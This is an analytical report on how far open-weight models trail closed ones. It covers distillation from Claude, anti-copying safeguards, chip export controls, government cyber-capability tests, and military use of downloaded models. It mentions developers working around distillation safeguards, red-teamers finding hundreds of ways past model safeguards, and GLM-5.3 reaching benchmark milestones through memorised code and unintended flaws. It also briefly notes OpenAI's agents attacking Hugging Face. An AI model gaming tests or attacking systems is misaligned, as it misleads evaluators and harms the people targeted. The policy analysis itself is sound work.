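Even the smallest of these savings is about as long as the whole gap that many recent estimates find between open and closed models. But the yearly falls already include savings from copying, so the figures in months are only illustrative.

### What outputs don't provide

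A small model can't store all the knowledge in a large one. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad set of skills. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tests of factual knowledge. A follower that wants broad abilities must therefore still pre-train a large model, which takes a lot of compute.

A developer that trains a model on Claude's outputs must also do its own reinforcement learning, because imitating Claude's solutions usually isn't enough for the model to perform well across many settings. Reinforcement learning requires many hard problems and software in which the model can attempt them and receive a score.

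In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert argued that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued the opposite, suggesting that Chinese companies could use the strongest American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replied that a large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them with a model such as Fable would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. A developer might also get equally good results from its own grading model.

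The volumes Anthropic reports for DeepSeek in February fit Lambert's argument. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would have been enough to grade several such runs, but Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers for fine-tuning.

The evidence is mixed on whether the strongest model makes the best teacher. According to Lambert, one of the best open reasoning datasets consists of answers from QwQ-32B, an old model by 2026 standards, and many people have tried and failed to improve on the dataset with stronger models. But *s1* got better results after replacing Gemini's chains of thought with R1's. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude suggests that it expected a newer teacher to help.

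Lambert thinks distillation can save a trailing developer a few months in a particular field by providing examples to start its own training. He and his co-host, Florian Brand, observe that other developers could train on the outputs of GLM or Kimi K3, yet this alone hasn't allowed them to catch up with either. This is good evidence that distillation isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence about how much it helps a company that already has a strong base model and plenty of compute.

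Leading labs can also withhold their best models, sell them only to selected customers, or block certain kinds of request. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such blocking may be one reason K3 is further behind in cyberattacks than in general skills, since Anthropic's filters block many of the answers it could have been trained on. K3's developers may also have put less effort into cyber skills.

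### Restricting access to models and chips

American developers have tried to make copying harder. According to The Insider, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about suspected campaigns in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The three security agencies later advised companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic added in October, which stop users from editing a conversation's history and restrict older Claude models' access to newer models' reasoning.

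Safeguards on one model may only lead a follower to copy another. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Zhipu had tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, found the model's defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had started using models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. If this is true, Moonshot was distilling American models by then, whether or not it had done so for K3.

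The safeguards may already have slowed Zhipu down. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is some of the most direct evidence that access to rivals' outputs affects when a follower releases its models, but it comes from a single anonymous source, and the delay had lasted only weeks when the article was published. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, an improved version built on an existing model, on 23 November.

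The US government found distillation harder to restrict. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. Commerce Department officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States had not added any of the companies to the list over distillation.

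Washington could act more directly by restricting access to chips. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centre operators have needed a licence to provide companies based in China with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The threshold is equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to GSMinfo. Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The Commerce Department will consider each case separately.

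Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation, because copying on a large scale requires advanced chips. The argument is stronger for building the large model that a follower needs first than for the copying itself, because fine-tuning that model on someone else's answers can be very cheap. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes a similar distinction in VOA's report. He expects safeguards against distillation to affect updates to existing models in the near term, and limits on rented computing power to have a major effect on pre-training of the next flagship models.

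The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then slip to mid-2027, according to GSMinfo. If the interval doubled, Moonshot's best model would be up to six months older by the time it was replaced, and the company's lag would grow accordingly.

It is uncertain how long chips will hold Chinese developers back. In April Ho thought the gap in total compute had probably changed little, but that export controls and America's rapid data-centre construction might widen it over the next few years. Leading companies may also be able to use their own models to speed up their research, which would increase their advantage even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

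By July, Lambert and Brand believed that Chinese companies had gained a lot of compute through renting and smuggling over the previous six to nine months. Brand noted that these companies have fewer customers, which leaves a larger share of their chips for training. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in determining whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

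### What this means for a group deciding whether to publish

If followers can already copy a skill from Claude, a small group's paper about the same skill may add little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a follower could match the skill in 4 months by training on Claude's answers, or in 3 months with the paper as well. The paper saves 1 month. If Anthropic then blocks the copying, the same follower might need 10 months on its own or 7 with the paper, so the restriction triples the paper's catch-up acceleration to 3 months.

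The argument that followers can copy the frontier anyway is therefore strongest for skills that anyone can buy access to, particularly narrow ones. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers from o1, so even a university team can copy on this scale. The argument is weaker for skills that leading companies withhold or block. It fails if the small group is ahead of the frontier in its own field, because no leading model then has the skill to copy.

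How much the group's work helps a follower also depends on what the group publishes. A large set of past questions with known outcomes could provide automatic rewards for reinforcement learning, which a follower would otherwise have to build for itself. That might save the follower months, even if it has full access to Claude. A collection of Claude's forecasts would be of little use to a follower that can buy the same forecasts from Anthropic.

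If the group sold access to a finished tool instead, it would probably find distillation harder to detect than Anthropic does, since it has fewer staff and can't compare activity across millions of customers.

Anthropic may also cut off followers' access to Claude after the group publishes. A paper that added little while they could use Claude freely may then be one of the few sources they have left. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that followers look for substitutes quickly.

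## Cyber capabilities: from closed models to open weights

Several independent testers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at breaking into computer systems. The lag matters more here than in contest mathematics because closed developers watch for misuse of this skill and keep its strongest forms from most customers. People who repair software need much the same abilities as attackers. They also have to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that someone could use to break in, and they often build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, to show how serious it is.

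### The UK institute's July study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of open-weight models' lag behind the frontier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) had released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 an experienced practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models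 of four months earlier. V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI based its overall estimate of 4 to 7 months on GLM-5.2's results on the two parts. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even then.

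AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repeated runs don't help if the model always gets stuck before the end.

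AISI attaches several cautions to these results. It probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it didn't try to get the best out of them with special prompts or software. It has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats the networks as weaker evidence. When a model stalls partway through a network, testers can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. The networks also have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

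GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models released in February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever recorded, and its study can't show how soon open models will match them.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model.

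*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included the ExploitBench test, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, a model receives the flawed software and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of set milestones it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

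On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone first gave it access. They called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few tests.

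Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI also called it the most capable open model for cyber tasks but put the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

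| Open model | Tester | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber score | 4 months |
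| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | CAISI's cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

### Why these figures don't form one trend

The headline figures aren't all directly comparable. They fall from a lag of 6–10 months to 4–7 and then rise, but the last figure comes from Epoch AI, which uses different tests from AISI's. CAISI assessed both GLM models and found a lag of about four months each time. The best evidence of a real change is AISI's comparison with 2025, because AISI chose the 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones, but it hasn't published the earlier results in detail.

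The measured gap can depend as much on the choice of test as on the date. V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks and more than seven on the network, and CAISI (2026) put its overall capability lag at about eight months. In Zhipu's own results, reported in Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

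A gap in percentage points also can't be converted into months. In CAISI's report of 8 July, the best American score on ExploitBench was 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, a gap of 36 points. In the joint test two weeks later, the gap was 52 points even though GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher than before, probably because the institutes compared it with newer American models.

Some of the scores may also measure something other than skill at attacking. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites a finding that models often reach ExploitBench's milestones through a flaw other than the intended one, which they used in 36% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws planted in open-source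 programs. The model would have less remembered code to draw on with a company's private software. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code, so this may not change the lag much, but it inflates all the scores.

### Did safeguards keep cyber skills out of Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 seemed much closer to the frontier in general skills than in exploit development. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters kept exploits out of the Claude answers that Moonshot allegedly used to train K3. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such filters turned off, so they measured skills that ordinary customers could not have copied.

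This is plausible and fits Anthropic's claim that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills. But nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3's training data contained, and there are other explanations.

Moonshot may already have been weak in cyber skills. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics. Safety filters can't explain the small gain in mathematics.

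Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on cyber tasks than its rivals trained their models. GLM-5.3 suggests how much difference such training could make. Zhipu said that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from later training, noze reports. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Accounts differ on whether Zhipu intended this improvement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained the model on cyber tasks, while KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the skills emerged from broader training in software development. Either way, a company in a similar position to Moonshot doubled this skill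 in about two months without a new base model.

Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of copying Claude, so GLM-5.3 doesn't show that a developer can build these cyber skills without copying. But it is evidence against the idea that filters on Claude prevent other developers from gaining them. Lebovic (2026) made a similar point in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, published in April, about GLM-5.1's cyber skills.

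It is also possible that K3 was not unusually weak at cyber tasks. It beat GLM-5.2 on both joint tests, and CAISI considers GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber as Opus 4.6, which came out just over five months before K3. K3 was therefore probably no more than five or six months behind on cyber, close to the 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 estimated for its general skills. The gap in scores looks so large because closed models improved so much after February. GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cyber than overall, since CAISI put its general capabilities level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. If filters were keeping cyber skills out of Chinese models, one would expect the cyber lag to be longer than the overall lag.

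This last explanation seems the most likely, though the joint test was small and combining results from different tests is risky. Running Opus 4.6 and other closed models from February on the same tests as K3 would help settle the question. If safeguards keep a skill out of copied data, a paper or dataset that teaches that skill would save followers more time than one about ordinary programming.

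### Preparation time

Until an open model catches up, attackers can get a new cyber capability only through a closed model whose developer tries to stop them. AISI calls this period preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws. It is usually shorter than the lag between closed and open models, because it begins only when the closed developer gives defenders access and can end early if someone steals the weights or gets past the safeguards.

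The best example so far of a closed model's cyber capabilities is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected defenders in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Firefox's developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

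Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results to both the new model and better ways of directing models, running them at scale and filtering out false reports. Small groups often publish this kind of scaffolding, and attackers could use it with an open model to find flaws to exploit. Defenders' time to prepare can therefore shrink even if no one releases new weights.

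Fasano and colleagues think the head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders is over. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its view needs independent support. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag provides some, because it puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with closed models from April. But Epoch AI's estimate, if counted from the same release, puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. If that is right, defenders still had a couple of months left, a large part of the roughly five months they had to prepare.

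If a publication helps an open-weight developer reach this level one month sooner, defenders lose a fifth of those five months.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until the fix reaches them. A published fix helps attackers locate the flaw, which they can then exploit against anyone who hasn't updated. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits at modest cost. Anthropic had reported by June that Mythos Preview could build exploits from published fixes, so this ability spread from a restricted model to one that anyone can download in a few months.

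Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it delivers a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This secrecy helps less if an attacker's model can work from the fix alone. Software makers then need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which is harder because the defenders' thousands of discoveries add to the number of fixes.

### What a developer can't take back

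AISI points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, close accounts, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can then remove that training. Releasing the weights therefore ends the time available to prepare for whatever the model can do.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix these weaknesses for every customer at once, but Zhipu can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyberattack tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the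 test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious requests, but none in a test of exploit development.

Some control remains over the use of a model as large as Kimi K3, because many users would need a hosting company to run it, and that company could watch for misuse and close accounts if it chose to. A government or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips could run the model without a hosting company.

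Governments may also have very little time to act on a test. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) noted that Moonshot planned to release K3's weights four days after AISI and CAISI published their assessment.

Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks to assess the model's security risks and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu first gave the model to selected partners and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive cyber functions. One observer told them that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of developing exploits.

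Two weeks was enough for partners to find and fix some flaws, but Glasswing's members had months. Zhipu can check who uses the sensitive functions on its own service, but it can't check people who run the weights themselves.

### How much risk does an open release add?

The case for holding back weights depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out how to assess it. An assessor identifies a specific threat, examines the existing risk and defences, and then asks what risk open models add and how easily people could defend against it. The paper found that research at the time was insufficient to estimate the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

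Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, were more worried about what models might soon be able to do. They argued that the risks of releasing the weights of some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should withhold those weights, at least at first. Developers could provide many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

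The two papers can be reconciled. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence about existing models and found that it showed little. Seger and colleagues were concerned with the decision to release a model's weights, which nobody can reverse if the evidence arrives later. Both papers predate any open model that could complete a simulated attack on a company network, so little can be inferred about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 from the lack of evidence in 2024.

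The added risk may still be modest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that security researchers can already find many of the same flaws without these models. Criminals can also misuse closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. However, planning an attack is a different skill from breaking into a network, and filters against hacking wouldn't necessarily catch it.

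The Axios argument is strongest for attackers who already have expert staff. Groups without experts gain more, because a cheap model could do work they could not otherwise afford. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use GLM-5.2 for hacking soon after its release. These discussions show that attackers are interested in the model, but not how much damage they have done with it.

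The result also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 may add only a little risk compared with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it adds much more compared with having no capable open model at all. If each developer measures its release against the previous one, every step can look small while the total risk keeps growing. Similarly, several teams can each truthfully say that their own paper saved a follower little time, even if the papers together saved a lot.

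In computer security, disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the software's maker can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns against assuming the same of AI research, since defenders may have no comparable fix for a harmful use of AI. Cyber-capable models are an intermediate case, because defenders can repair each flaw a model finds but those repairs don't stop it from finding more. Defenders benefit more than attackers only if they can find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Epoch AI's study of published fixes shows how defenders can lose even when they find a flaw first.

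The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk have so far not covered open models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models may carry a higher risk, but he suggests testing all powerful models, open or closed.

### Defenders who use open models

Defenders also have good reasons to want open models. They can run one on their own machines, so confidential data about an attack stays inside the organisation, and no provider can change or withdraw the model in an emergency. They can also adapt it to their own systems. A closed model may refuse to help them, because studying an attack involves many of the same requests as carrying one out. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for roughly frontier-level cyber work. Cisco has released its own open-weight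 models, called Antares, that look for vulnerabilities in code.

The best-known defensive use came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one such attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

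Both are probably right about the defenders they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who know how to run large models and can respond to an attack within hours. A hospital may have a small IT department and old equipment that it can't easily update, so it depends on its suppliers to turn better tools into protection. Open weights help defenders like Hugging Face immediately and such a hospital only after a delay, while attackers can use them from the first day.

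The Hugging Face case also suggests that a defender may not need the latest open model. GLM-5.2 was useful against agents from a frontier developer even though AISI had found it 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. One incident can't show how often this is true. But if older open models are good enough for much defensive work, developers could hold back the weights of a more dangerous model for some months and defenders would still have useful models.

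## State actors: military research on downloaded models

A military that downloads a model's weights can run them on a network with no internet connection, where the developer can't see how it uses them. An early and well-documented example comes from China. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had turned one of Meta's Llama models into a tool called ChatBIT.

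### What ChatBIT was

Six researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT in a paper published earlier that year. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. The team wanted a model that could gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. They started from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Reuters calls it Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama was released.

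The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites their paper in explaining low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to do this. LoRA leaves the original weights alone. For a table of weights *W*, it learns two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses

*W* + *BA*

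instead of *W*. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 80,000, so the team has to train only 0.3% as many numbers.

The fine-tuning may not have achieved much, because fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, and a small model from early 2023 had few. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted it because there was so little data, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That is a weaker reason, since those trillions are for pre-training and fine-tuning needs far less, as *s1* showed with 1,000 examples.

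The published tests were also weak. The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Llama model, using BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored higher, but a model trained on military text will tend to use military phrases whether or not its answers are right. In one published example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna didn't. Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung traces that figure to a claim about Vicuna, so it doesn't measure ChatBIT's ability.

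The researchers hoped to use later versions of ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They didn't say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters couldn't confirm what it could do.

### Meta's reply

Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use of its models unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing the licence once the weights were public. A spokesperson said the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Within days, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security work (Fortune, 2024).

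Meta was probably right that ChatBIT itself mattered little, but it wasn't the only such project. Cheung describes a study at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a large defence company, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program adjusted them in real time. In one simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25–31%. Researchers at Norinco, another defence company, used Llama 2 to direct simulated troops.

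The model was outdated, but newer ones were available on similar terms. A military team starting work in autumn 2024 could have downloaded Llama 3.1-405B, which had briefly matched the best closed model.

China's spending suggests that the PLA would eventually have obtained a suitable model, but it doesn't show how soon. The better argument for Meta is that Chinese alternatives already existed. Alibaba released its first Qwen weights in August 2023, about six months after the first Llama. In October 2024, a month before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a PLA buyer asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Llama therefore probably saved the ChatBIT team a few months at most.

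### Procurement notices since 2023

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI to support command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Another CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards over the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. The awards are better evidence than the requests because they show the PLA chose a supplier. But both datasets end a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they can't show how the PLA responded to it.

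*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes some of the later requests. Military buyers wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, among others. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or produce propaganda.

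Counts of notices that name DeepSeek are much smaller. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens over six months on a PLA platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, or over four million in that time. Most of the four million presumably concern ordinary supplies, but dozens is still few for an army the size of the PLA. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

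By 2026, buyers were naming more developers. IANS describes a May document in which the PLA specified DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models for developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access. In July, a buyer asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions. These examples come from a US congressional report by two Republican committee chairmen who want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so the selection may not be representative.

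A procurement notice shows only that a buyer wanted something. The buyer may cancel the project, the supplier may fail to deliver, or the system may work badly. Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, so some requests did lead to purchases. But a contract doesn't show that soldiers use the tools, and the congressional investigators didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

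Analysts can also count one project twice. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range on which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range that uses the same two phrases. These may be separate purchases that share standard wording, or two stages of one purchase. Counting public notices also misses secret purchases and units that download a model without buying anything. The number of notices is therefore a poor estimate of use, and could be too high or too low.

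### What the research papers add

Chinese military researchers have published many papers on DeepSeek. One, cited by Cheung and Lau, claims that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40% compared with models like GPT-4. Another claims that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones.

Some of this literature contains basic mistakes. Cheung and Lau report that some artillery-academy experts consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and think the "more compact" V3 would suit them better. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, so the two are the same size. The experts may have confused V3 with R1's small distilled versions. A paper recommending a model for the battlefield isn't good evidence that its authors have tried it there.

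Other military authors warn of unstable results, tests with too few samples, and recommendations to attack targets too aggressively. The uses of DeepSeek that Cheung and Lau do find are more ordinary. A senior engineer involved in China's J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said his team used it in aeronautical research. Police forces are testing it on surveillance video and case records, but mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

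Taken together, the documents make it very likely that the PLA is experimenting with open-weight models in many areas. They don't show how much better it fights as a result.

### Three kinds of state

What a release is worth to a government depends on the country's own AI companies, engineers and chips.

| State | Value of a paper | Value of a dataset | Value of downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
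| Has near-frontier developers | High for its companies, if the method is new | High for its companies, if such data are scarce | Low, unless the model beats domestic ones |
| Has skilled staff but little compute | High for fine-tuning or scaffolding, low for pre-training | High if it has a model to fine-tune | Very high |
| Has neither | Almost none | Almost none | High only if someone else runs or packages the model |

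China is in the first group. McFaul and Bresnick believe that its companies, rather than its government, build its most capable models, and the PLA then adopts them. A foreign paper that helps Alibaba improve Qwen can therefore help the PLA even if no military researcher reads it. The companies and the military may also be in direct contact. The congressional investigators said that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

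A military still has to prepare its data, secure servers and staff, and it can use a capability only once these and the model are ready. Suppose a foreign paper lets a military get a better model in month 2 instead of month 6. The paper saves three months if the military's preparations finish in month 3, but no time if they take until month 9. Public datasets may not shorten the preparations much. Cheung describes Chinese researchers building military datasets from dialogue records, classified documents and feedback from personnel, and foreigners don't publish such material.

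Evidence about the other two kinds of state is thin. RAND (2026), for example, used website visits to study where Chinese models were gaining users, and that method would miss a ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines. What follows about these states is therefore mostly inference.

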